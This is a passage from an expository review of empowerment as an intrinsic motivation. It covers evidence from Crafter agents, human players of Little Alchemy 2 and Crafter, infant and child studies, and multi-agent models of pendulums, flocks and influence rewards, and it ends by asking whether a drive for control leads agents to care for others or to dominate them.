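In Crafter, the player explores a two-dimensional world, gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights zombies and skeletons. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, but the empowered agents received no reward for unlocking them. After a billion steps in a fast version of the game, they unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, while the best earlier method based on an intrinsic drive reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. Their estimated empowerment also rose steadily during training.

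In one episode, the agent followed the potential policy to collect wood, build a crafting table and make a wooden sword. The researchers then ran several skills, each starting from that same point, which led the agent to plant a tree, collect stone, build a furnace, make a pickaxe or defeat an enemy, among other things. The figure of 7 to 8 achievements counts both stages, including what the agent did while following a randomly chosen skill.

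The agents also avoided and killed enemies. Early in training, they built shelters out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. The main examples of these behaviours each come from a single training run. Pictures from the other four runs also show agents building, but the researchers selected the pictures and did not count how often agents built.

For comparison, the researchers describe an agent that received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to craft anything complex. The empowered agent had a reason to do both, because materials and tools gave it more control and dying would have ended that control. This supports the claim that empowerment can motivate an agent beyond its immediate needs, although the researchers give no figures.

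#### How much of this comes from empowerment

The agent measured its control over the inventory alone, which favoured behaviour that unlocks the game's achievements. The inventory has 12 kinds of item, and obtaining each kind for the first time unlocks a separate achievement, out of 22 in total. An agent that learns to produce many different inventories will therefore unlock achievements too. It is unclear how much of the agent's lead over earlier methods comes from measuring control over the inventory alone.

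Some of the exploration also came from using a reward that departed from empowerment. The skill policy's reward measures how well an outcome fits the chosen skill, then subtracts how well it fits skills in general. The subtraction is needed for a valid estimate of empowerment, but it discourages exploration. The researchers therefore left it out at first and phased it in between 600 million and 1.6 billion steps, so it was at only 40% strength after a billion. Agents trained without it throughout unlocked more than nine achievements, though their estimates no longer measured empowerment. Including it throughout led to far fewer achievements. Agents therefore achieved less when the reward was closer to true empowerment, which supports Salge and colleagues' older view that empowerment needs a curiosity drive alongside it.

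The agents were not mortal in Christov-Moore and colleagues' sense either. When one died, it started again in a new world and could learn from its mistake. For nearly every step in the game, the researchers also ran an extra step in a copy of the world to train the classifier, and no animal can copy its world. People playing a similar version of Crafter took about five steps per second. At that speed, a billion steps would take them more than six years without a break, even without counting the copies.

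The agents were also short-sighted. Their discount factor was 0.95, so an event 100 steps away counted for less than 1% as much as an immediate one. That much foresight is enough to make an agent run from a zombie but not to make it store food for a distant shortage. The argument made by Christov-Moore and colleagues depends on long horizons, which this experiment hardly tests.

Agents in Crafter also cannot produce unbounded novelty, because it has a fixed set of materials, tools and enemies. The agents became more capable as they trained, as one would expect early in an open-ended process. But AdA levelled off in a world with 25 billion tasks, and the empowered agents unlocked only about a third of Crafter's 22 achievements. The researchers did not test whether an observer could predict the agents' later behaviour from what they had done earlier.

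### People who combine elements

People provide a different kind of evidence, since nobody programmed them to seek empowerment. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (1.3%) produce anything. Players receive no external reward.

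Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can help make. A human can help make 83, including a hacker and a ninja, while an alien can help make only a UFO. This measure counts future options rather than calculating channel capacity, but the idea is similar. Players do not know in advance which combinations will work, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate what a player might expect from the words' meanings.

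They then compared each combination players chose with a random one they could have chosen. Empowerment predicted the choices better than a preference for elements the player had rarely used, with weights of 0.38 and 0.22 in their statistical model. Players were also more likely to continue after finding an element with many uses. Success alone made them less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop after a success.

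A simpler explanation is that people choose combinations they expect to work, which would look like seeking empowerment because a failed combination can't empower anyone. To test this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with failures. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, but its weight, now based on the game's actual rules, was only 0.08. Expected success therefore probably explains much of the original effect.

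The preference also depended on what people already knew. In a follow-up experiment, 97 people played a smaller version of the game and 98 played one with the same rules but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Unlike the online players, both groups earned rewards for finding new elements. Empowerment influenced choices in the first group, whose members found 89 elements on average, but had no positive effect in the second, whose members found 28. People can apparently seek empowerment only when they have some idea of where their actions will lead, as Mantiuk and colleagues argue for artificial agents.

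Brändle and colleagues' model keeps its expectations fixed during the game. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) applies the same ideas to language models playing Little Alchemy 2, but updates the expectations as the game goes on. An element's empowerment score rises when it helps to make something new and falls slightly when a combination fails.

Little Alchemy 2 is also an easy place to seek control, because players keep every element they find and nothing can kill them. They never have to choose between gaining options and staying safe. Players can also run out of new elements to find, and nine of them found all 720.

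### People in Crafter

Crafter does have dangers. Lidayan and colleagues studied 24 adults and 26 children playing it, and found that people who achieved more also had higher empowerment. They also trained agents on curiosity and on variety, but not on empowerment, which they calculated afterwards from what each player had done. The adults explored better than all these agents, which needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar scores. Most of the children and about half of the adults had played Minecraft before, so they may already have known what a pickaxe was for.

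The link between empowerment and progress may also come partly from how people design games. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes that progress in a game usually increases the player's empowerment. A player who wanted only to finish the game, or to impress a friend, would also gain control.

People may also explore by setting themselves goals, which Brändle and colleagues mention as another possible explanation of their results. Lidayan and colleagues found some evidence for this when they recorded what players said to themselves. In a very small sample of ten children who talked enough to be included, those who more often stated a goal, such as getting meat, unlocked many more achievements. How often they asked questions was not linked to achievements. A child who wants meat is pursuing a particular result rather than as many options as possible.

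### Infants, children and control for its own sake

Infants are a better test of whether people want control for its own sake, because they have little prior knowledge and no game to win. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick. In similar experiments, babies kept moving the mobile even when they hardly looked at it, except for a quick glance to check that it was working. They smiled and cooed when their own actions moved the mobile, but not when it moved regardless of what they did.

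In a more recent version, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, as if to compare the results. A baby who only wanted to see the mobile move should have kept kicking. These studies support the idea that babies have an early interest in control, though an interest in learning how the mobile works would lead to much the same behaviour.

Toddlers also learn causes more easily from actions than from events that involve no action. If two-year-olds see a hand push a toy car into a block and a light come on, they will push the car to turn on the light. If the car moves by itself, they look towards the light when it hits the block, so they have noticed the connection, but they do not try to use it. From about age four, children can also work out what to do from events that involve no action. This fits Gopnik's view that causal understanding begins with what people can make happen.

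Yiu and colleagues tested the idea more directly with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines that turned one star into another, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. One machine made the same star whichever slot was used, another made a star that matched the size of the slot, and the last made stars of random sizes. The researchers describe the first machine as controllable but not variable. However, the choice of slot gives zero bits of control over the first and random machines, and log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits over the matching machine. Empowerment therefore predicts that participants will prefer the matching machine.

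When participants had to choose a machine to make new things for work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the matching machine. Both groups also used it correctly more often than chance when they had to make hats of particular sizes or light bulbs of particular brightness. In a further experiment with two machines, most participants could tell which one controlled size and which controlled brightness. These results are good evidence that children recognise control, but weaker evidence of what they want. The matching machine is the best tool for making a small hat, so someone with no interest in control for its own sake should choose it too.

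The researchers also asked which machine participants would keep to play with. Most adults (59%) still chose the matching machine, but only 31% of the children did, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. If children sought empowerment for its own sake, they should have preferred the matching machine most clearly in play. They had already watched each machine make nine stars, so the random one may have been the only machine that could still surprise them. It resembles the noisy television, and choosing it fits a drive for novelty better than a drive for control.

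## Several agents, each seeking control

The children who chose among the star machines had each machine to themselves, but an agent's control is harder to define when someone else is working the same machine. Suppose you and another person are each at one of the staircase light's two switches. You both decide at the same moment whether to flip, and the light changes only if exactly one of you does. If the other person never flips, you have 1 bit of control over the light. If they flip one time in ten, you have 0.53 bits, the same as with the faulty lamp. If they flip at random half the time, you have 0 bits, even though your switch works perfectly.

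The single-agent definition needs a fixed probability for each outcome of each action. With two agents, that probability also depends on what the other one does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues deal with this by fixing the second agent's policy and averaging over its actions. If $a$ is the first agent's action, $b$ the second agent's, and $\pi(b\mid s)$ the second agent's policy, then

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

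This gives a definite answer as long as the second agent's policy is given. If both agents seek control, though, we have to calculate as if each tries out its actions freely, which adds noise to the effects of the other's actions. On the staircase, if both people flip half the time, neither has any control. If one holds still and the other flips half the time, the one who flips has 1 bit and the other has 0. In both cases, neither person could gain control by changing only their own behaviour, so the definition no longer gives a single answer.

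### What two agents gain by coordinating

In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked how much two agents could jointly control. In their main example, the agents stand side by side on a line of cells. Each can step left, step right or stay put, and they move at the same time. Neither can enter a cell that the other still occupies. There are nine pairs of moves but only six outcomes, because four of the pairs leave both agents where they were.

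The left-hand agent's control depends on what its neighbour does. If the neighbour steps away, the agent's three moves have three different results, which gives it 1.58 bits of control. If the neighbour stands still, pushing against it has the same result as staying put, so the agent has only two different results and 1 bit of control.

If the two agents could coordinate, they could make all six outcomes equally likely and so control log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits between them. If they choose independently, they can control at most 2.5 bits, which they achieve when each has a 1/2 probability of stepping away from the other. Two of the outcomes then have a probability of 1/4 and the other four a probability of 1/8. Coordination makes no difference if the agents start two cells apart, or if they cannot stay put. Capdepuy and colleagues searched about 1.5 million simple channels and found none in which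 coordination more than doubled what a pair could control.

They expect agents that seek empowerment to start coordinating spontaneously. The calculation only weakly supports this, because the 2.58 bits are for the pair together, while each agent seeks control for itself. A shared signal can still help selfish agents take turns. If the two people on the staircase alternate, each has 1 bit of control half the time, which is better for both than flipping at random.

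### Treating the other agents as noise

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate empowerment for each member of a group. It treats the group as an interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver but the signals leak into one another, as when several telephone calls share a frequency. Each agent sends a signal through its actions and receives it through its own later sensor readings.

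1. Predict what will happen if no agent acts. Then work out how much a small action by each agent would change its own later state and the state of every other agent. This replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation.
2. Give each agent a limited amount of power, and imagine that all of them act at random within their limits. For each agent, add the effects of the others' actions to the noise in its sensor.
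3. Find the way of distributing one agent's power that gives it the most control despite this noise.
4. Do the same for the next agent, and keep going round the group until the distributions stop changing.

In bits, the empowerment of agent $n$ is then

$$\mathcal{E}_n=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{|K_n+N_n|}{|N_n|}$$

$$K_n=C_nF_{nn}S_nF_{nn}^{\top}C_n^{\top},\qquad N_n=Z_n+\sum_{m\neq n}C_nF_{nm}S_mF_{nm}^{\top}C_n^{\top}$$

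Here $S_m$ describes how agent $m$ distributes its power over its actions, and $F_{nm}$ how strongly those actions affect agent $n$'s later state. $C_n$ selects the part of that state that agent $n$ senses, and $Z_n$ is its sensor noise. $K_n$ is agent $n$'s own signal, and $N_n$ is everything that obscures it. The vertical bars denote the determinant, which measures how large a region the readings spread over.

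If each agent senses only one quantity, the formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise). An agent with a signal of 3 and noise of 1 has 1 bit of empowerment. If a second agent adds 2 units of interference, the first agent's empowerment falls to 0.5 bits.

#### Water-filling on a raft

The third step matters when an agent can control more than one thing. Suppose a robot on a raft has 4 units of power to divide between moving forwards and moving sideways, and its sensor noise is 1 unit forwards and 3 units sideways. A method called water-filling gives the best division. If you pour 4 units of water into a tank whose floor is at height 1 on one side and 3 on the other, the water settles at height 4, with 3 units above the low side and 1 above the high side. The robot should therefore use 3 units of power forwards and 1 sideways, which gives it 1.21 bits.

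If a second, identical robot joins the first on the raft, and half the power of each robot's movements reaches the other as noise, the second robot faces noise of 2.5 forwards and 3.5 sideways. It therefore puts 2.5 of its power into moving forwards and 1.5 into moving sideways. This changes the noise for the first robot, which switches to 2.75 and 1.25. After a few more rounds, both settle at about 2.67 and 1.33, and each has 0.77 bits of empowerment.

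The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither robot can gain by changing its own division of power. But both could do better by coordinating. If one moved only forwards and the other only sideways, they would have 1.16 and 0.61 bits of empowerment respectively, and if they regularly swapped roles, each would average 0.89. Without an agreement this arrangement is unstable, because the robot moving sideways would gain by putting half its power back into moving forwards.

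As with a single agent, these distributions are used only to score the current state. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, an egoistic agent takes the action that most increases its own empowerment, and an altruistic agent takes the one that most increases the empowerment of another agent specified by the researchers. Both assume that all the other agents will do nothing at that moment. The equilibrium therefore applies only to the hypothetical actions used to score the state, and the agents' real actions need not be best responses to one another.

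### Two pendulums and a tendon

The smallest group in Shah and colleagues' experiments consists of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. An elastic tendon connects their tips, so each pulls on the other. Each agent senses only its own angle, and the calculation covers the next 1.3 seconds. A pendulum has the most control when it is upright, because a slight push then determines which way it falls, whereas a hanging pendulum swings back after a push.

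When both agents were egoistic, the outcome depended on the strength of their motors. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually reached the top and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. If the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could stand upright together, although each agent's empowerment was generally lower than in states where one agent dominated. If both motors were very weak, neither pendulum reached the top. Shah and colleagues describe the outcome for similar motors as cooperation, but neither agent gave any weight to the other's control.

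This limits an earlier, more hopeful suggestion. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) argues that an agent that rebuilds the world to gain control also makes it more empowering for others, so a group of such agents could improve their surroundings together, like insects building a hive. That is plausible for a staircase that anyone can climb, but it fails for the unequal pendulums because the strong agent's best position takes control away from the weak one.

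The researchers then made the right-hand agent altruistic, while the left-hand agent kept seeking its own empowerment. The left-hand pendulum now stood upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not get up when both agents were egoistic. The stronger the altruistic agent was, the weaker the left-hand agent could be and still reach the top.

### A flock in two streams

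The second experiment uses a standard model of flocking that Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues published in 1995. Every agent moves at a constant speed and tends to turn towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues simulated 125 such agents in a space whose opposite edges join up. They also let each agent sense its own heading and adjust how fast it turned.

The order parameter measures how well a flock lines up:

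$$\phi=\frac1N\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat v_i\Big|$$

where $\hat v_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction agent $i$ is moving. If all the agents move the same way, $\phi$ is 1. If 63 of them move east and 62 west, the arrows nearly cancel and $\phi$ is 0.008.

When the agents did not seek empowerment, the flock soon lined up, with an order parameter close to 1, and the agents' average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent sought its own empowerment, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment remained much higher. These agents first formed filaments and then a single band in which two streams moved in opposite directions, rather than scattering as an order parameter of 0 might suggest.

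The alignment rule probably explains this. In a simple version, each neighbour turns an agent by an amount proportional to the sine of the angle between their headings. If an agent turns 10 degrees away from neighbours that shared its heading, each pulls it back with a strength of sin 10°, or 0.17, so the effect of its turn soon disappears. A neighbour moving the opposite way turns it further off course equally strongly. If half the neighbours are going each way, the pulls cancel and the agent's turn lasts.

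The same reasoning fits another test with 100 agents, in which one leader sought its own empowerment and the other 99 sought the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose. The helpers lined up with one another, and the leader moved in the opposite direction. This arrangement probably gives the leader's steering the greatest effect, because all its neighbours amplify its turns, although it looks like disobedience. The helpers gave up their own freedom of direction to produce this effect. Helping one agent can also take control away from bystanders, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) argues about assistants.

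### Why other flocks line up

An earlier model produced almost the opposite result from a very similar motive. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated agents that try to keep as many different views as possible within reach, a motive they call future state maximisation. Each agent is a disc with a ring of 40 sensors, and a sensor switches on if other discs fill more than half its field of view. At each step, the agent can continue at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees to either side.

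The agent looks four steps ahead to choose its move. Each of its five possible moves leads to 156 future positions, including the one it reaches first. The agent works out what it would see from each position if all the other agents flew straight, counts the different views, and makes the move with the highest count. It ignores any future that follows a collision. This is similar to counting reachable cells on a grid, except that the agent counts views at every step instead of only at the last.

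Fifty such agents formed a cohesive flock, although the model had no rule for staying together or flying in the same direction. The flock's order parameter was about 0.98, within 1% of a typical value for starlings. The agents avoided predicted collisions so effectively that they collided hundreds of times less often than in a control simulation.

| | Shah and colleagues | Charlesworth and Turner |
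|---|---|---|
| **What an agent tries to control** | Its own heading | Its view of the others |
| **Built-in tendency to align** | Yes | No |
| **Space** | Opposite edges join up | An unlimited plane |
| **What an agent expects from the others** | Random actions that add noise | Straight flight at a constant speed |
| **Order parameter** | Near 0 | About 0.98 |

The difference in what the agents sense is enough to explain why the second flock stays together. An agent that leaves the group soon sees nothing, whatever it does next. A single neighbour more than about 25 disc radii away fills less than half a sensor and disappears from view. Two agents flying in opposite directions move apart by 20 radii per step, so they lose sight of each other within about two steps. If they fly side by side, each can keep changing its view by speeding up or turning slightly. These agents need others nearby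 to have something to control, whereas for Shah and colleagues' agents the others are mostly a disturbance.

The two models also differ in the other ways listed in the table, so comparing them does not cleanly test the effect of sensing. A simpler model isolates that effect. In *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2025) examined a grid of sites that each point up or down, treating each site as an agent that can flip or stay as it is. Each site senses how far it agrees with its four neighbours. If two neighbours point up and two point down, flipping does not change what the site senses, so it has 0 bits of empowerment. Otherwise it has 1 bit.

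If the neighbours point up or down at random, they split evenly in six of sixteen cases, so average empowerment is 0.625 bits. If the whole grid lines up, it is 1 bit. Agreement gives these sites more control, whereas it gave the flocking agents less. But if each site sensed only its own direction, it would have 1 bit whatever its neighbours did. An ordinary physical rule decided when the sites flipped, so they were not seeking empowerment, but the example shows that the choice of sensor can determine whether conformity helps or harms control.

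Keeping options open does not always bring a flock together, either. When Charlesworth and Turner started their agents too far apart or facing in too many directions, the swarm split into separate groups, because the agents could not foresee the more varied views that a single flock would offer. A longer horizon made splitting less likely. Very fine sensors also disrupted flocking by making every view unique, the same problem as in the Tragedy of the Greek Gods.

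### Clusters that come and go

The patterns in these flocks form and then persist. An older experiment came closer to continual change. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv first let agents wander at random on a grid and measured how much control each agent had over the number of others nearby. Control was greatest at an intermediate density, because agents had little to sense when the grid was sparse and no room to move when it was crowded.

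They then put 1,000 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and let them seek empowerment. Each agent counted the others in the 7-by-7 square around it. After every million moves, the researchers pooled all the agents' experience, recalculated how much control each count gave, and had the agents move towards the most empowering counts. This changed how the agents clustered and therefore what they experienced next, so the next recalculation changed their behaviour again.

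Over about 1,000 of these rounds, the agents formed dense clusters, membrane-like rings, regular patterns of holes, and groups that pulsed between high and low density. Some structures lasted for many rounds, but every one that Capdepuy and colleagues observed eventually gave way to another. The agents' average empowerment stayed below about 0.007 bits, so even in the most elaborate structures they had very little control over what they sensed.

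It is unclear whether the changes would have continued. Very similar structures appeared in many separate runs, which suggests a limited repertoire. The pooled record also made the rule harder to change over time, because a new round was a tenth of the evidence after ten rounds but only a thousandth after a thousand. But a small change in the evidence could still reverse the order of two nearly equal counts and lead to different behaviour.

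### Rewards for influencing others

In all these models, an agent seeks control over its own future readings. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward agents for changing what other agents do. For agent $k$, the influence reward is

$$c_k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)\,\|\,p(a_j\mid s_j)\big)$$

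The first probability describes what agent $j$ does given the action $k$ has taken. The second averages this over all the actions $k$ might have taken. Suppose $k$ moves half the time and stands still half the time. If $j$ goes left nine times in ten when $k$ moves, and one time in ten when $k$ stands still, the reward averages 0.53 bits. If $j$ acts the same way whatever $k$ does, the reward is 0.

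Jaques and colleagues call this a social form of empowerment. Averaged over time, it is the mutual information between the agents' actions under the policies they actually follow, so it is closer to effective empowerment than to potential empowerment.

The influence reward was tested in two games in which agents collect apples. Each agent can gain in the short term by being greedy, but the group does better if everyone cooperates. Groups with the influence reward eventually collected more apples than groups without it. In a game that also required agents to clean a river, one influential agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movement that there was an apple they could not see.

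In a second experiment, the agents could send one another messages, and the researchers rewarded agents whose messages changed what the listeners did. Agents that responded more to messages tended to collect more apples, with correlations of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other. This fits the idea that the messages were useful, since a listener rewarded for collecting apples could ignore misleading messages.

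Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative. An agent could earn the influence reward by blocking a corridor, because that changes what everyone behind it does. The agents also had a task, which was to collect apples. In the river game, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, but the agents still chose their movements to collect apples. These experiments therefore show that a reward for influence can improve cooperation on a task, but not that agents with no task would cooperate.

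### Settled patterns and missing bodies

Most of these groups seem to fail the novelty condition for open-ended behaviour. Once a pendulum is upright or a flock has split into two streams, an observer has little left to learn about the overall pattern. Charlesworth and Turner say their agents reach the ordered state and stay there, although individuals keep changing places within the flock. The shifting clusters from 2007 are a partial exception, but nobody tested whether an observer could learn to predict them.

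The agents also lack the bodily needs that the argument from embodiment depends on. The pendulums and the flocking agents do not eat, tire or die. Charlesworth and Turner's agents plan as if a collision would end their future, but discs that do collide pass through each other unharmed. The apples in the influence experiments are only points, and an agent that collects none carries on as before. If agents had real bodily needs, they could affect one another in a way that noise does not capture. A rival that eats the last of the food may end an agent's control permanently, whereas interference makes that control less precise only while the interference lasts.

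A limited search found no study that combined mortal bodies, an empowerment objective, several learning agents and an open-ended world. Some studies include some of these features. The agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* sought empowerment in a survival game, but not as a group. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024) proposes training "mortal agents" to generate their own goals, but their underlying drive is homeostasis. *Learning to Choose* (2026) applies empowerment to several pieces of software that work together, but it treats them as one system with no bodies to maintain.

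In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, simulated fish learned to group under each of four intrinsic drives, and on one measure they were at least as social as real adult fish. If many drives lead to grouping, we learn little about empowerment in particular from finding that empowered agents form groups. A convincing experiment would have to compare empowerment with other drives in the same bodies and world.

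*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes some of the missing work. One planned experiment would limit the agents' energy so that they could not stay in a comfortable routine indefinitely. Limited energy may not be enough by itself, since the empowered agent in the four rooms also had to eat and still settled into a routine. Another experiment would connect many agents, each with its own intrinsic reward, to see whether they organise themselves into something more complex.

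## From control to care, or to domination

The agents in those groups looked after one another only when researchers rewarded or instructed them to. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue, however, that mortal agents which seek control over long periods, in a world they share with others, may come to care for some of them. They define care as activity that supports the wellbeing and survival of oneself or another because of an intrinsic drive, not an external reward.

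### How control could lead to care

Other agents affect which futures an agent can reach. A partner can lift the other end of a log, for example, and a rival can eat the last of the food. An agent that looks far ahead therefore has to model the others, and it can often reach more futures by coordinating with them. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that a reliable partner can become part of the self that an agent maintains, so that the partner's welfare matters in its own right. In the first version of their paper, they add that helping others to survive could carry a mortal agent's striving beyond its own death.

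Suppose Ana lives on an island with two beaches, so she has 1 bit of control over where she spends the day. A ferryman can take her to any of eight places, which raises her control to 3 bits. He then falls ill and will die unless she nurses him for five days, during which she can't go anywhere. Nursing him is worth $3\gamma^5/(1-\gamma)$ to her, and leaving him to die is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. She will nurse him if her discount factor is above about 0.80, so her care depends on a fairly long horizon.

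It also depends on her needing this particular ferryman. If a replacement were due tomorrow, she would have more control if she let the first one die. If the patient were a stranger who could never do anything for her, she would have no reason to help, whatever her discount factor. This part of the argument doesn't explain why people look after the dying, who can give little back.

Ana also doesn't need the ferryman's goodwill if she can force him to row. Christov-Moore and colleagues grant that compelling another agent can raise one's own empowerment. An obedient captive gives Ana the same 3 bits as a willing friend, so her drive gives her an interest in the ferryman's health but not in his freedom. The friend is better only if force makes the captive less reliable. For example, if the captive took her to a random wrong place one time in five, her control would fall to 1.72 bits. An agent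 strong enough to prevent such sabotage loses this reason to cooperate.

An agent might come to care about others by extending the boundary of its self to include them. *Trust as Extended Control* describes how people extend their control through technology, such as a crane, once they can predict how it will respond to them. It treats trust as confidence in these predictions. This plausibly explains how a partner could come to feel like part of oneself, but it doesn't explain care, since a crane operator can trust a crane without minding what happens to it. Trust of this kind could even favor domination, because a servant who never refuses is more predictable than a friend.

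Control can be divided very unequally within a shared self. Ana and the ferryman together have 3 bits of control if she can choose among eight places and he has no choice, or if she can choose between two places and he can independently choose among four. An agent that maximised the pair's control would be indifferent between these arrangements. The argument about death has another gap, because Ana's own empowerment is zero once she is dead, however well her friends are doing. She has a reason to help them outlive her only if she already counts them as part of herself.

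### Seeing a need and sharing it

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests whether agents with bodily needs will help each other. The first experiment is modeled on studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and an agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a 10% chance per step of dropping to low. At every step, the Possessor either eats or passes the food to the Partner. The run ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

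The Possessor's reward was the reduction in its homeostatic drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. In two of the four versions, the researchers added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

They trained each version 20 times.

| Does the Possessor see the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's energy enter its drive? | What the Possessor learned |
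|---|---|---|
| No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | It passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | It passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low |

In a second world, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five cells and carry it to the Partner at the other end. Each agent used 0.003 units of energy per step, and a meal added 0.1. The run ended if either agent's energy was more than 1 unit from its setpoint. In one version of this experiment, the Possessor could see the Partner's energy only through an "expression" made of five numbers. It learned to interpret this by practising on its own expression, which its body generated from its energy in the same way.

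Runs lasted about 350 steps on average when the Possessor only observed the Partner's state, and between 2,147 and 2,812 steps when that state was also part of the Possessor's drive. A Partner that starts at its setpoint and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the Possessors that only observed were apparently letting their Partners starve.

In a third environment, both agents could move and gather food. Very low energy or a random accident could leave either unable to move until the other brought food. Both would have benefited from a habit of rescuing each other, but agents without the coupled drive did not learn to help.

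#### Did care emerge, or did the researchers build it in?

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this work in support of their view, because extending the self to include others "appears to facilitate the emergence of care". But in the cited work, the researchers added that extension themselves and chose its weight. Suppose both agents in the row of cells are 0.6 units below their setpoints. Eating a meal lowers the Possessor's drive by 0.11, and giving the meal away lowers that drive by half as much. The Possessor will therefore feed itself first unless the Partner is roughly twice as far from its setpoint. With a weight of zero, the Possessor would have no reason to feed the Partner.

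The experiments do show that noticing another's need is not enough to make an agent help, and that an agent with a coupled drive can learn to interpret another's needs from its own. Yoshida and Man (2024) had already concluded in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* that helping requires some motive beyond each individual's homeostasis.

This is evidence against the idea that bodily needs alone produce care, but it does not test empowerment. The agents sought homeostasis, and each run ended as soon as either agent died, so no agent had to live on without its partner. The homeostatic formula has no term for death, so a well-fed Possessor was not penalized when the run ended. An agent that sought control would have lost all of it then, which would have given it a selfish reason to keep the Partner alive.

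Sharing its food would not prove that such an agent cared. Suppose a Possessor in the first world is rewarded for its one-step control over its own energy. When its energy is low, eating raises it and passing the food leaves it low, so the agent has 1 bit of control. When its energy is high, it will probably stay high either way, so the agent has only about 0.05 bits. This Possessor would do best to stay hungry, eating only when it was about to starve and passing the food at every other step. The Partner would thrive even though the Possessor had no interest in the Partner.

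A coupled homeostatic drive also produces a limited kind of care. In the first two worlds, the Partner is confined and the Possessor has no way to release it. Even if the Possessor could, the formula would give it no reason to as long as the meals kept coming.

### The pet behind the fence

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested something closer to concern for another's freedom. Their agent shared a small arena with its pet, which moved at random. The agent could walk anywhere and use a lever in one corner to open or close a fence that, when closed, confined only the pet. The agent followed the maximum occupancy principle, with a weight of 1 on the variety of its own actions and a weight $\beta$ on the unpredictability of the next state, which included the pet's position.

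At $\beta=0$, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it had started. At $\beta=1$, the fence was open nearly all the time. The agent kept it open by using the lever less freely, which made its own behaviour slightly less varied. Christov-Moore and colleagues call the behaviour "proto-altruistic" and emphasise that the agent had no explicit objective concerning others.

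However, the agent valued the pet only for its unpredictability. A pet that picks at random among nine moves adds 3.17 bits of unpredictability in the open, but only 2.58 bits beside a closed fence that blocks three of the moves. An object moving at random, such as a tumbleweed, would have given the agent just as good a reason to open the fence. The agent would have had almost no reason to open it for a pet that walked straight to its food every day, even if the food was on the other side. With a negative $\beta$, which brings the principle closer to empowerment, the agent would tend to keep the fence closed.

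### Companions and villains

A more direct approach is to include the other agent's empowerment in the objective. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, did this for a computer-controlled companion that accompanies the player of a dungeon game. The companion chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$0.2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_C\mid a]+0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_P\mid a]+0.3\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_T\mid a]$$

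where $\mathcal{E}_C$ is the companion's own empowerment and $\mathcal{E}_P$ the player's. $\mathcal{E}_T$ is transfer empowerment, the companion's potential influence on what the player senses. It keeps the companion close enough to help. With this term, the companion followed the player through a narrow corridor that it would otherwise have avoided.

The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, even when the enemy was no threat to the companion. When enemies threatened both of them and the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first, letting the player get hurt, and then killed the player's attacker. When the next hit would have killed the player, the companion sacrificed itself. With the weight on the player's empowerment set to zero, the companion had no reason to protect the player.

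The companion also needed a form of trust. The original version sometimes fled from the player because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. An agent that maximises control can thus avoid a friend simply because the friend is armed. The researchers corrected this by making the companion ignore any player action that would probably kill it. They therefore designed in the companion's trust as well as its concern for the player.

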